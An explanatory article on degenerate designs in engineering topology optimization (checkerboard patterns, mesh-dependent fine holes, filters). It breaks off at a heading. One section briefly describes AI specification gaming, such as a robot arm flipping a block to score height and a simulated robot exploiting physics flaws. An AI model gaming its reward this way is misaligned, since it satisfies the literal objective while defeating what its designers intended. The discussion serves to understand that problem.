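# Degenerate but valid designs from engineering optimizers, and what they teach about specifying goals for AI

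## How a design optimizer works and how its results go wrong

Design optimization uses software to choose the shape, layout or settings of an engineered object to minimize or maximize some number. Its most developed branch for solid parts is topology optimization, in which the software decides where in a given space to put material and where to leave holes. Car, aircraft and machine makers use it widely, and researchers have extended it to acoustics, fluid flow, optics and microscopic devices. Some of the designs it returns satisfy every stated requirement but are useless. How this can happen depends on the parts of an optimizer, all of which a wall bracket can illustrate.

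### The parts of an optimizer

An engineer is designing a flat steel bracket to be bolted to a wall along its left edge, with a weight hanging from its free end. The bracket must fit inside a rectangle twice as long as it is high, and the engineer has enough steel to fill half of that rectangle. They want the bracket to give as little as possible under the weight.

Software cannot work from that sentence, so the engineer translates it into a specification with four parts. The design variables are the quantities the software may change. Here the engineer divides the plate into small square cells and gives each one a density from 0 (void) to 1 (solid). The objective is the number to minimize, here a measure of how much the bracket flexes under load. The limits are the conditions every design must meet, such as using no more than half the plate's steel. The evaluator, usually a simulation, scores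 each design. The fifth part of the optimizer, the search method, picks the next design to try.

The design variables have a large effect on the result, although they look like the most routine of these. Westra, Olarte Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization*, optimized nearly this bracket with three descriptions of its shape (hexagonal tiles that switch on or off, straight beams, and curved beams) and three search methods. The description influenced the results more than the search method did. If the variables describe only movable beams, even a very good search can only produce a structure made of beams.

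### The standard stiffness problem

The bracket is an instance of the most studied problem in the field, minimum compliance. Compliance is the work the loads do on the structure, force multiplied by movement, so low compliance means a stiff part. With $N$ cells of equal size and a density $\rho_e$ for each cell $e$, the problem reads

$$\min_{\rho}\; c(\rho)=F^{T}U=\sum_{e=1}^{N}E(\rho_e)\,u_e^{T}k_0u_e$$

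$$\text{subject to}\quad K(\rho)\,U=F,\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\rho_e\le f,\qquad 0\le\rho_e\le 1 .$$

$F$ lists the loads and $U$ the resulting displacements. The equation $KU=F$ is the condition for equilibrium, in which the structure has deformed until its internal forces balance the loads. The number $f$ is the fraction of the plate that may hold steel, here one half. *Efficient topology optimization in MATLAB using 88 lines of code* (Andreassen, Clausen and colleagues, 2010) contains a complete program for this problem, and much of the field learns from it or its predecessor.

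The matrix $K$ comes from the finite element method. Nobody can solve the equations of elasticity exactly for an arbitrary shape, so the method divides the body into cells (the mesh) and tracks only how their corners move. In two dimensions, a square cell has four corners, each free to move horizontally and vertically, so the vector $u_e$ holds eight movements for each cell. The method uses simple interpolation to estimate the movement between corners. A small fixed matrix $k_0$ relates the eight movements to the eight corner forces for material of unit stiffness. Multiplying $k_0$ by each cell's stiffness $E(\rho_e)$ and adding up all the cells gives $K$. The approximation is good when the true deformation varies gently from cell to cell, but the computed stiffness can be badly wrong when the deformation varies sharply within a single cell, because four corners cannot represent it.

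These calculations have become very large. In *Sliced Tensor Operators for Large-Scale Topology Optimization*, Zuidberg Dos Martires and da Silva (2026) ran 50 design iterations on a three-dimensional problem with more than 809 million unknown displacements in about 24.5 minutes on a single graphics processor.

What stiffness should a half-dense cell have? The usual answer is a rule called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization):

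$$E(\rho)=E_{\min}+\rho^{p}\,(E_0-E_{\min}).$$

$E_0$ is the stiffness of solid steel. $E_{\min}$ is the tiny stiffness assigned to void cells, because the equilibrium equation might not have a unique solution if their stiffness were zero. The exponent $p$ is typically 3. At that value, a cell at density 0.5 uses half as much of the steel allowance as a full cell but supplies only about one eighth of the stiffness, so the search tends towards cells that are nearly full or nearly empty. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) calls intermediate densities "uneconomical" under this rule.

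With $p=1$, a grey cell, one between void and solid, provides stiffness in proportion to the material it uses. The problem is then convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016) note in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization* that its unique solution contains large grey regions. In a flat plate, grey can be read as a thinner sheet, but that doesn't help an engineer who wants a part cut from plate of one thickness. Lazarov and colleagues add that penalizing grey cells works only if some constraint directly or indirectly limits the volume of material. Without such a limit, a grey cell's low stiffness for its material is no longer a disadvantage, because the optimizer can use as much material as it needs.

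### Following derivatives, or varying and selecting

Gradient search asks how the score would change if each design variable changed slightly. For compliance the answer has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial \rho_e}=-p\,\rho_e^{\,p-1}(E_0-E_{\min})\,u_e^{T}k_0u_e .$$

The last factor measures how much cell $e$ deforms under the load. Once the program has solved $KU=F$, it has every value in the formula, so finding the derivatives for all the cells, whether a thousand or a million, takes almost no extra computation. The program of Andreassen and colleagues then compares each cell's benefit per unit of material with a common threshold. It raises the density of cells above the threshold, lowers the density of those below, and adjusts the threshold until the total matches the steel allowance. Then it solves the equilibrium equation again and repeats the process.

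Evolutionary search needs no derivatives, so it can use any evaluator that returns a number, including commercial simulators whose inner workings only the vendor can see. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as replication, variation and selection. The program copies a design's data, changes the copies at random, scores them with a fitness function (another name for the objective) and breeds from the best. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance the robot covers before it falls.

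Methods that don't use gradients need far more evaluations when there are many variables. Sigmund (2011), in *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, used a gradient program to rerun a published evolutionary optimization of the bracket above, on a mesh of 24 by 12 cells. The gradient run needed 60 evaluations and, after rounding each cell to solid or void, reached a compliance of 64.18. The evolutionary method had needed 15,730 evaluations to reach 64.25, even with mirror symmetry imposed, which halves the number of variables. Without symmetry it took 19,800 evaluations and reached only 65.79, although the larger design space contains every symmetric design. The search is hard because there are about $10^{85}$ ways to fill half of 288 cells. Even a gradient run that estimated derivatives crudely, by changing one cell at a time, would have needed 17,340 evaluations,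 fewer than the evolutionary method used without symmetry.

Sigmund's article is a polemic and the comparison covers one easy problem, but nothing about it suggests that finer meshes would help search without derivatives. Using fewer variables does help. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (2025) gives evaluation counts for a standard wing section. With eight shape variables, Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial, took 30 evaluations. The gradient methods took between 19 and 322, including derivative evaluations. With sixteen variables, Bayesian optimization needed 441 and the best gradient method 32. Sigmund also concedes that search without derivatives may be useful where the score jumps, where good designs lie in disconnected regions, or where there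 are too many local optima to smooth away. Car crash simulations are a practical case, and Westra and colleagues argue for describing the shape with few variables there.

Both families of optimizer search using only the score, so errors in the score mislead both. A gradient-based method follows the derivative of a wrong score towards the error as smoothly as it would follow a correct one towards a better bracket. A method that selects among random variants keeps a design that happens to trigger a simulator bug over a real improvement whenever the bug produces a higher score.

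### Five ways to get a degenerate design

A degenerate design meets the engineer's specification and scores well but fails to serve the specification's purpose. The fault lies in the specification rather than the search, so a mediocre bracket from a search that stopped early is not a degenerate design. A specification can lead to degenerate designs in at least five ways.

The evaluator may misjudge some designs. Every simulation is accurate for some shapes and poor for others, and a search over thousands of shapes tends to select those whose errors improve the score. In topology optimization, the classic example is the checkerboard, a region of alternating solid and void cells that appears far stiffer than it is when simulated on a mesh of four-cornered cells. Sigmund and Petersson attribute it to bad numerical modelling, and *Neural topology optimization* (2024) still lists a filter against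 these patterns as a standard component. A hinge made of two cells that touch at one corner has a similar cause. A bracket in disconnected pieces can also disrupt the solver and produce a spurious score, so Westra and colleagues measured the gaps between pieces and penalized them before running any simulation.

Results can also go wrong when the physics is correct, because the objective can omit something the engineer wanted. The compliance problem includes no requirements for drilling, casting or inspection. *A practical review on promoting connectivity in topology optimization* (Cool, Aage and Sigmund, 2025) observes that without added constraints the method often produces complex designs that are difficult to manufacture. The simulated tower that scores as a fast runner by toppling over is another example, because the score measured movement and the designer wanted it to walk.

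Some problems have no best design. Sigmund and Petersson explain that if every point of the plate must be either solid or void, adding more holes while keeping the same amount of steel will generally make the structure stiffer. For any bracket, then, there is a stiffer one with finer holes. A computer still returns an answer because a mesh has finitely many cells, but the fineness of the holes is then set by the cell size rather than by any engineering consideration.

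The tested conditions may also be narrower than real use. A strut that would brace the bracket against a sideways knock barely strains under a weight that hangs straight down, so its $u_e^{T}k_0u_e$ in the derivative above is close to zero. Its benefit falls below the threshold for keeping material, and the program removes it, which is correct under the specification. The evaluator also scores the exact geometry on the screen, while the workshop makes something slightly different. Lazarov and colleagues warn that amendments after the optimization can in many cases "completely destroy the optimality of the solution".

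Last, the model may limit a different quantity from the one the engineer meant, even when the score is right and the objective is complete. Void cells keep the stiffness $E_{\min}$ and so remain in the simulation as very soft material, so a limit that the program checks in every cell also applies to material that nobody will make. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, report a less obvious example from their own system, in which a language model sets up topology optimization problems. The system rules out very fine detail by averaging densities over a neighbourhood whose radius is set in cells. It also computed its final designs on finer meshes than the engineer had specified. The radius stayed the same in cells but shrank in millimetres, so the finished design could contain finer detail than the original setting allowed.

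The causes can act together, and each needs a different repair. Better cells remove most checkerboards but don't correct for a missing sideways load. Where no best design exists, refining the mesh makes the problem worse.

### The same problem in AI, and what engineering adds

AI researchers call much of this specification gaming. The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the older and more general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

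One of Krakovna and colleagues' examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over. This is an omission in the objective, like the bracket that no workshop can make. Another example is a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting flaws in the simulated physics, which are an evaluator error. Four of the five causes fit such examples well. Problems with no best design fit awkwardly, because the optimizer exploits no loophole in them.

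Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss an unintended solution that a strong one finds. The specification therefore needs to be more accurate as the search improves.

The engineering cases are worth studying in detail because the true physics is known independently of the evaluator. Engineers can therefore measure the gap between score and performance, while few people who train a chatbot to be helpful can measure the equivalent error. An engineer who distrusts a score can recompute it with a finer mesh or better cells, or build the part and load it. Some stiffness problems also have exact solutions to compare against, and Sigmund and Petersson describe a relaxed version of the problem, which allows every physically possible elastic material and so gives an upper limit on how efficient any structure can be. In Sigmund's bracket,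 the program's own grey design scored 76.88, where lower is better, and the solid-and-void version scored 64.18. The part one would actually cut was thus about a sixth better than the evaluator's score for the grey design indicated.

Known physics does not determine what the engineer wanted, though. Yang and Wang draw on a standard distinction in computational science between verification, which checks whether the program solved the equations correctly, and validation, which checks whether those were the right equations for the intended use. In their tests, the wrong problem statements passed all the automatic formulation checks, and the solver could converge on them. Finding the errors required comparing each statement with a reference reading of the brief, which Yang and Wang had to supply themselves.

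## Checkerboards: an error in the simulation becomes a design

If the engineer runs the bracket problem on a mesh of square cells with $p=3$ and no further precautions, parts of the result will probably be checkerboards, in which solid cells touch only at their corners. In *HoneyTop90*, Kumar (2022) obtained such patches on a standard test beam at two mesh sizes, 90 by 30 cells and 180 by 60, using the program of Andreassen and colleagues without a filter. The patches are useless as structure, however well they score, because solid squares that meet only at points cannot pass a load from one to the next.

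### An apparent microstructure

Sigmund and Petersson report that engineers once believed these regions were some sort of optimal microstructure. They had decent grounds, because Bendsøe and Kikuchi, whose 1988 paper started the field, had let the optimizer fill a plate with composites full of microscopic holes. That approach does produce designs with large perforated regions, and a chequered patch could look like a coarse drawing of one. Li, Steven and Xie (2001), in *A simple checkerboard suppression algorithm for evolutionary structural optimization*, mention a further argument from 1992, when Díaz and Kikuchi showed in a vibration problem that ever finer checkerboards could approach a solid plate of half the thickness.

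The belief did not last long. Jog and Haber (1994), in *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design*, concluded that the cause was "numerical rather than physical in nature". A year later, Díaz and Sigmund calculated the stiffness that a finite element program computes for a checkerboard.

### Where the false stiffness comes from

Take a large checkerboard of solid and void cells with side $h$ and thickness $t$. Move all the corners as if the whole patch were a single sheet under uniform strain. Every solid cell then has the same uniform stress $\sigma$, and holding a cell in that state takes a force at each of its corners. Write $s_x=+1$ for a corner on the cell's right side and $-1$ for one on its left, and $s_y=+1$ for the top and $-1$ for the bottom. The force is

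$$f=\frac{th}{2}\begin{pmatrix}s_x\sigma_{xx}+s_y\sigma_{xy}\\ s_x\sigma_{xy}+s_y\sigma_{yy}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two diagonally opposite solid cells meet at each corner inside the patch. If the corner is the top right of one, it is the bottom left of the other. Both signs flip, so the two forces cancel. The void cells contribute practically nothing. Every interior corner is therefore in equilibrium, and the uniform strain solves $KU=F$.

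Half the cells are solid, and each stores as much energy as it would inside a solid plate. The patch therefore appears half as stiff as solid material, both in shear and when stretched in any direction. No real layout can match that. For example, if the engineer cut the same steel into parallel strips, the plate would keep half its stiffness along the strips and have none across them.

In a real checkerboard, all the load passes through points of zero width. In two-dimensional elasticity, a force concentrated at a point produces an unlimited displacement there, so the true stiffness is zero. A four-node cell, whose only nodes (tracked points) are its corners, cannot reproduce this because the material next to a corner cannot deform independently of the rest of the cell.

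Díaz and Sigmund used a solid with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, meaning that a free strip of it narrows by 0.3% when stretched by 1%. Its moduli are 1 for the stress per unit of stretch when the sides cannot move, 0.3 for the sideways stress produced by the same stretch, and 0.35 for the resistance to shear. The table compares this solid with several ways of using half as much material.

| Patch | Stretch | Sideways | Shear |
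|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Checkerboard, four-node cells | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Checkerboard, nine-node cells | 0.172 | 0.0941 | 0.1159 |
| Uniform grey, density 0.5, $p=3$ | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.0438 |
| Real checkerboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four-node cells and $p=3$, a checkerboard appears four times as stiff as uniform grey made from the same amount of steel. The ratio is $2^{p-1}$ in general, so the advantage comes from the penalty on grey, and at $p=1$ the two appear equally stiff. At $p=3$, half the material gives less than half the stiffness when it is spread as uniform grey, but the simulation still computes half the stiffness when solid and void cells alternate, because neither is penalized. This also explains the half-thickness plate of 1992, since a sheet of half the thickness has exactly the stiffness that the faulty simulation computes for a checkerboard.

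A gradient search does not need luck to find the pattern. Start from uniform grey at 0.5 and raise alternate cells by a small amount $\delta$ while lowering the others by the same amount. Diagonal neighbours still have equal densities, so their corner forces still cancel and the strain stays uniform. Leaving out the tiny $E_{\min}$, the apparent stiffness relative to solid is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)^3+\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)^3\right]=\tfrac18+\tfrac32\,\delta^2 .$$

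This rises steadily from 0.125 at $\delta=0$ to 0.5 at $\delta=\tfrac12$. A slight unevenness in a grey region is enough to start the process, and every step towards the full checkerboard improves the score.

The effect on a whole design is smaller, because checkerboards cover only part of it. In *Checkerboard-free topology optimization using polygonal finite elements*, Pereira, Talischi and colleagues (2010) optimized a cantilever with square cells and again with the same number of irregular polygonal cells, which are less prone to checkerboards. On the coarsest mesh, the square-cell design had patches of checkerboard and a compliance of 36.06 (lower is better), while the polygonal design had no checkerboards and a compliance of 37.76. The square-cell designs scored 4 to 5% better at all three mesh sizes, despite the useless patches. Pereira and colleagues then repeated the runs with densities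 averaged over a fixed distance, which prevents checkerboards with either type of cell. The scores were then within 1% of each other (42.53 and 42.40 on the coarsest mesh), so the earlier gap probably came almost entirely from the checkerboards.

### Why a better simulation is only a partial cure

The obvious fix is to improve the simulation, for example by using nine-node cells, which have extra nodes at the middle of each edge and at the centre. Under uniform stress, the middle node of an edge carries two thirds of the force on that edge. In a checkerboard, the cell across the edge is void, so nothing balances this force. The node moves, the edge bends, and the material near the corners can stretch more than the rest. The apparent stiffness against stretching drops from 0.5 to 0.172, much closer to the true value of zero.

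That is still too high when the penalty on grey is strong. For a patch stretched equally in both directions, the nine-node checkerboard has

$$\frac{0.172+0.0941}{1+0.3}\approx 0.205$$

of the solid's stiffness, whatever the value of $p$. Uniform grey has $0.5^{p}$, which falls below 0.205 once $p$ exceeds about 2.29. Sigmund and Petersson cite the same figure from the 1995 paper as the limit for one specific example, and other loads shift it. For shear along the cell edges, the moduli in the table put the crossover near 1.6. At the usual $p=3$ the equally stretched checkerboard beats grey by 0.205 to 0.125, so the optimizer still has a reason to make one. The engineer needs a high $p$ to get rid of grey and a low $p$ to keep checkerboards out.

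Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, list several groups who saw mild checkerboards with eight- and nine-node cells. These include Jog and Haber, whose own stability analysis had classed those cells as stable. The extra nodes also increase computing time. Li and colleagues cite a buckling problem in which eight-node cells removed the checkerboards but made the calculation take five times as long.

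Adding unknowns to each cell does not necessarily help. In *Effects of planar element formulation and numerical integration order*, Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009) tested four-node cells whose corners can also rotate, a type that engineers derive from an eight-node cell. A checkerboard of these cells had the same computed stiffness as one of plain four-node cells. Using fewer sample points inside each cell to compute the stiffness of eight- and nine-node cells did lower the checkerboard's stiffness. In *Checkerboard-free topology optimization using non-conforming finite elements*, Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2003) kept four nodes but dropped the requirement that neighbouring cells' displacements match all along their common edge. They report complete control of checkerboards, which they checked on three examples.

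More generally, Sigmund and Petersson say that when the density is constant within each cell, checkerboards appear if the simulation has too few displacement unknowns per cell to capture the effect of the density pattern. A large mesh of four-node squares has about two displacement unknowns per density, while one of nine-node squares has about eight.

The condition also applies when engineers deliberately describe the design at a finer resolution than the simulation uses. In multiresolution methods, each simulation cell contains many densities, which can make optimization about 3 times faster in two dimensions and 30 times faster in three. Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar (2018), in *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization*, describe a pattern related to the checkerboard that can then appear inside the cells. It consists of disconnected or loosely connected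 bits of material that the simulation cannot model correctly. Averaging the densities suppresses these patterns but blurs the detail the method was meant to provide. More elaborate cells also reduce them but use up much of the time saved. Gupta and colleagues instead refine the simulation only where an error estimate or a check for the patterns indicates a need.

Simulating a finished checkerboard design on a finer mesh exposes the error less clearly than an engineer might expect. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) describes such a test on a checkerboard of 8,192 cells, using meshes with up to 256 times as many cells. The score got worse, but the estimated error hardly changed, because the many contact points make convergence very slow. A modest refinement can therefore leave much of the false stiffness in place.

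### Averaging inside the search, and smoothing afterwards

Better cells needed more computation, so engineers looked for ways to keep using the simpler ones. One early remedy ties neighbouring cells together in small patches, so that each patch acts as a kind of larger cell. According to Sigmund and Petersson, this reduces checkerboards but does not remove them entirely.

Averaging over neighbours works better. Sigmund's 1994 filter keeps the simulation unchanged but replaces each cell's derivative, which guides the search, with a weighted average over the cell and its eight neighbours. Li and colleagues use a similar average in a method that removes the least useful cells step by step. They average the values of the cells that meet at each corner, then give each cell the average of its four corners. On a square mesh, this gives the cell itself a weight of 1/4, each neighbour sharing an edge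 1/8 and each diagonal neighbour 1/16.

With these weights, solid and void cells in a perfect checkerboard receive the same averaged value. A cell and its four diagonal neighbours are of one kind and have a combined weight of $\tfrac14+4\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac12$, while the four edge neighbours are of the other kind and have the other half. The averaged value therefore gives the search no basis for favouring solid cells over void ones, or the reverse.

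Li and colleagues optimized a cantilever for stiffness, and one pass cleared its checkerboards. In a vibration problem, some remained until a second pass, which reduces the cell's own weight to 14%, removed them. Li and colleagues also saw the pattern in designs for buckling and for heated structures, where the 1995 stiffness argument does not directly apply. They suspected that the same poor behaviour of four-node cells was the cause, but thought the mechanism was not fully understood.

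The theoretical drawback of averaging is that the result is no longer the derivative of the stated objective. Sigmund and Petersson criticize heuristic fixes of this kind for producing "pictures that people want to see" without anyone knowing which problem the program has solved. They still rank an extended version of the filter as one of the two most promising methods, because it takes little computation and gives good results.

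Sigmund and Petersson reject using image processing to blur the checkerboards into even grey after the optimizer has run to the end with the false stiffness. They write that this "ignores the underlying problem and should be avoided", and warn that many commercial programs for displaying results smooth their images automatically.

By the arithmetic above, at $p=3$ a region of half-dense grey has a quarter of the stiffness that the simulation calculated for the checkerboard it replaces. The optimizer placed and sized the surrounding struts to share the load with the stiffer patch, and smoothing the image afterwards doesn't change them. The reported compliance is also still that of the chequered design. Averaging during the search avoids this problem, because the next simulation tests whatever layout the averaged derivatives produce and the rest of the structure can adapt.

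Smoothing also hides the symptom that would have alerted the engineer. A plot can hide it even without deliberate image processing. The method in *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) optimizes all the stiffness components of each cell directly, so there is no single density to plot, and a checkerboard may not be visible.

### Changing the cells or moving the variables

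Another approach is to choose cells that cannot form the pattern. In a honeycomb mesh, three hexagons meet at each corner and any two of them share an edge, so two solid cells can never touch only at a corner. Kumar ran the test beam with hexagons at $p=3$ and without a filter, and no checkerboards appeared. The designs still had thin members that changed with the mesh, so hexagonal meshes still need a filter or some other limit on fine detail. Hexagons also roughly double the number of displacement unknowns, from 60,802 to 121,400 on a mesh of 300 by 100 cells. The three-dimensional equivalent is harder to build because it needs cells with fourteen faces or irregular polyhedra. *Topology Optimization Using Polytopes* (2013) reports that polyhedral cells also reduce checkerboards in three dimensions.

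Rahmatalla and Swan kept the squares but attached the densities to their corners instead. The density then varies continuously across each square, so it cannot jump from solid to void at an edge. Checkerboards disappeared as expected, but in a beam 60 squares long and 10 high, the interior filled with layers and islands of solid and void that were hard to interpret as a structure. Jog and Haber had already classed this combination of squares and corner densities as unstable, but had not shown what form the instability would take. The layers faded on finer meshes and vanished when Rahmatalla and Swan limited the total length of the design's edges.

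### What current software does

The diagnosis is now generally accepted for stiffness problems. *STORX* (2026), a MATLAB framework for structural optimization, describes the checkerboard as a well-known result of overestimated stiffness and prevents it with a density filter. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) confirms the cause and adds that suitable regularization stops the pattern from persisting as the mesh becomes finer.

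Commercial programs differ in how much they leave to the user. In the Tosca Structure manual, *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, SIMULIA tells users that a checkerboard "is not a valid design". The program applies the filter by default, and SIMULIA recommends a radius of twice the average cell edge. A larger radius removes detail from the design.

Altair's OptiStruct has a dedicated checkerboard control, which is off by default according to Altair's *DOPTPRM, CHECKER*. Turning it on leaves a layer of partly dense cells between solid and void, so Altair suggests setting a minimum member size instead. That setting includes checkerboard control and ends with a phase that targets this layer. Altair's *Minimum Member Size Control*, from the 2020 manual, recommends a minimum size of 3 to 12 times the average cell size. Even with this setting, checkerboards may in rare cases return in three-dimensional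 solids during the second phase of the optimization. An additional setting guarantees their removal but leaves many partly dense cells, and Altair advises using it only when necessary.

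## Problems with no best design: finer meshes, more holes

Kumar's hexagonal cells removed the checkerboards from the test beam, but the beam's thin members still changed with the mesh. This is a separate fault that a better simulation doesn't cure. Sigmund and Petersson illustrate it with the MBB beam, a standard test problem in which a long beam is supported at each end and loaded in the middle. SIMP produced a much more detailed structure on a mesh of 5,400 cells than on one of 600. The finer mesh changed the design itself, whereas an engineer would expect it to give smoother edges and a more accurate simulation of the same beam.

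### Why finer layouts score better

The extra detail comes from the problem itself, not from a simulation error. The solid-or-void problem generally has no best design, because for any layout there is a stiffer one with finer holes.

*The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures* (Allaire, Cavallina and colleagues, 2019) gives an example simple enough to work through. A square membrane has a fixed average thickness, but its thickness can vary from point to point between a minimum and a maximum. It should be stiff under a load spread evenly along its left and right edges, and flexible under a load spread evenly along its top and bottom edges. The objective is therefore to minimize $c_1-c_2$, the compliance under the first load minus the compliance under the second.

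Suppose the sides have length 1 and the thickness $h$ lies between 1 and 3 with an average of 2. A uniform membrane has compliance $1/h$ under either load, so at thickness 2 it scores $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$. Horizontal layers with alternating thicknesses of 1 and 3 do better. The vertical load crosses every layer, so its compliance is the average of $1/h$, which is $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac13)=\tfrac23$. The layers share the horizontal load, so its compliance is close to $\tfrac12$, the value for the average thickness. The score is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac23=-\tfrac16$.

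The layered membrane never reaches $-\tfrac16$. For $c_1$ to equal $\tfrac12$, each layer would have to carry load in proportion to its thickness, but the load arrives evenly along the edge. Near the edge, some of it must pass from the thin layers into the thick ones, which adds compliance. The band where this happens is about as deep as the layers are wide, so finer layers add less compliance. No other membrane reaches $-\tfrac16$ either, because $c_1$ falls to $\tfrac12$ only if the thickness is uniform, while $c_2$ rises to $\tfrac23$ only if the thickness is 1 or 3 at every point.

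This objective is unusual because it rewards flexibility, but finer structure also improves the design in many pure stiffness problems. The exception is a part under tension in one direction. Sigmund and Petersson point out that one thick bar is then exactly as good as several thin ones with the same total area. No change to the mathematics will produce a single answer, so an engineer can only add a preference, such as a minimum bar size.

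As the layers or holes shrink, the design approaches an even mixture of solid and void at every point. That mixture is not an allowed design, since each point must be one or the other. SIMP allows a density of 0.5, but it makes uniform grey far less stiff than fine strips of the same amount of steel running along the load. Strips are therefore still the better design, and a finer mesh allows finer strips. Talischi and Paulino (2013), in *An operator splitting algorithm for Tikhonov-regularized topology optimization*, also observe that SIMP has this problem because its penalty leads back to designs that are almost entirely solid and void.

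### Allowing more designs, or fewer

One remedy, relaxation, is to accept the mixture. Bendsøe and Kikuchi did this in 1988 by filling the plate with composites. Mathematicians have since proved that a best design for compliance exists if the composites may have layers that contain finer layers. A method called homogenization calculates the average stiffness of each composite, so the mesh does not have to resolve the layers.

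However, the best design usually contains large perforated regions, which few workshops can make. According to Allaire and colleagues, SIMP became popular as a simplified version that keeps the density and drops the composites, and 3D printing has now revived the original method. The engineer calculates the properties of a family of lattices in advance, optimizes how the lattice varies across the part, and then reconstructs a lattice with cells large enough to print. The printed part only approximates the ideal composite, but the engineer can choose the size of its holes.

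Engineers who need a plain solid part usually take the opposite approach, restriction, and rule out very fine detail. The oldest version limits the perimeter, the total length of all the outlines in the design:

$$\int_{\Omega}|\nabla\rho|\,dx\le P^{*},\qquad\text{or on a mesh}\qquad \sum_{k} l_k\,|\Delta\rho_k|\le P^{*}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the plate, $l_k$ is the length of the border between two neighbouring cells, and $\Delta\rho_k$ is the difference in their densities. Replacing one round hole with $n$ equal holes of the same total area multiplies the total length of outline by $\sqrt n$, so a hundred holes have ten times the outline of one. Any limit $P^{*}$ therefore eventually stops the splitting. Ambrosio and Buttazzo proved in 1993 that a best design exists under this limit.

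The limit $P^{*}$ is hard to choose because no formula connects it with the width of a bar. Engineers have to find a suitable value by trial, and if they set it too low, there may be no feasible design. Because the limit applies to the total length of the outlines, a design can still contain a very thin bar in one place if its outlines elsewhere are short.

On a mesh, a straight edge at 45 degrees to the cells becomes a staircase that is $\sqrt2$ times too long, so the perimeter limit favours edges that run parallel to the cells. Refining the mesh doesn't remove this error. Petersson proved that the sum converges to the total length of the edges' projections onto the two axes, instead of the true perimeter. Talischi and Paulino wrote in 2013 that the perimeter method had perhaps fallen out of favour, because it is difficult to implement on a mesh and to optimize reliably.

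Limiting how fast the density may change, so that $|\partial\rho/\partial x_i|\le c$ at every point, controls size more directly. Going from void to solid takes a distance of at least $1/c$ horizontally or vertically, and at least $1/(\sqrt2\,c)$ diagonally. Petersson and Sigmund proved that a solution exists and that designs converge as the mesh is refined. But the method adds as many as two constraints per cell, and Sigmund and Petersson considered it too slow for practical problems.

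Allaire and colleagues add that, for gradient limits in general, it is unclear how to choose the bound, and that the designs usually don't converge as the bound is loosened. This is expected if the problem without a limit has no solution for them to converge to.

Penalization instead allows grey but discourages it, either through SIMP or by adding a term such as $\varepsilon\int\rho(1-\rho)\,dx$ to the objective. This lets gradient methods work on what is really a choice between solid and void, but it does not guarantee that a solution exists. Petersson proved that under a perimeter limit, the solutions of the problem with the added term approach those of the solid-or-void problem as the penalty strengthens. A strong penalty also creates many local optima, so users often start with a weak one, under which the problem is nearly convex, and strengthen it in stages.

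### The density filter

The most common form of restriction today is a filter. The optimizer changes a density $\rho$, but the simulation uses an average of it over a neighbourhood of radius $R$:

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\int w(x-y)\,\rho(y)\,dy,\qquad w(d)=\frac{1}{W}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{|d|}{R}\right).$$

The constant $W$ makes the weights add up to one. The filtered density $\tilde\rho$ cannot change much over distances far shorter than $R$, whatever pattern the optimizer gives $\rho$.

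Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that the compliance problem with this kind of filter has at least one solution. The proof starts with a sequence of designs whose compliance approaches the lowest possible value. Because all the densities lie between 0 and 1, the sequence has a subsequence whose average density over any fixed patch converges, even if the pattern inside the patch becomes ever finer. Without a filter that is not enough, because a fine pattern of strips doesn't have the stiffness that SIMP assigns to its average density. With a filter, the simulated density at each point is itself an average over a fixed patch. It therefore converges at every point, and the stiffness and displacements converge too. The limit is an allowed design and has the lowest compliance.

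Bourdin also proved that with a fixed filter, at least a subsequence of the solutions on finer and finer meshes converges to a solution of the original continuous problem. In tests on a beam, the layout stayed the same as the cells became smaller than the filter and when their shape changed.

Enlarging the filter radius from 0.015 to 0.05 on a mesh of 150 by 50 cells raised the compliance from 232.5 to 281.7, because the larger filter excludes more designs. The theory works for any positive radius, so the engineer has to decide how much stiffness to give up for a simpler design.

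The proof does not cover a radius that shrinks with the cells. Zuidberg Dos Martires and da Silva tested both that case and a fixed radius. When they kept the radius fixed in physical units and refined a cantilever from 40,000 cells to 10.24 million, the arrangement of members and openings stayed the same, and the compliance stayed between 16.53 and 16.58.

In the second case, they kept the filter radius at 3.5 cells while the MBB beam grew from 4,800 cells to 9.72 million. They call these runs scaled problems rather than a mesh refinement because they enlarged the beam instead of shrinking the cells. Relative to the beam, though, the filter radius shrank as it would in a refinement, from about 3% of the modelled length to less than 0.1%, and the designs acquired more and finer members. Compliance fell by 12% as the mesh grew to 750,000 cells, then rose slightly on the two largest meshes,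 where the runs reached their limit of 10,000 steps before converging. Yang and Wang's system made the same mistake by setting the radius in cells and then refining the mesh.

### What convergence proofs now cover

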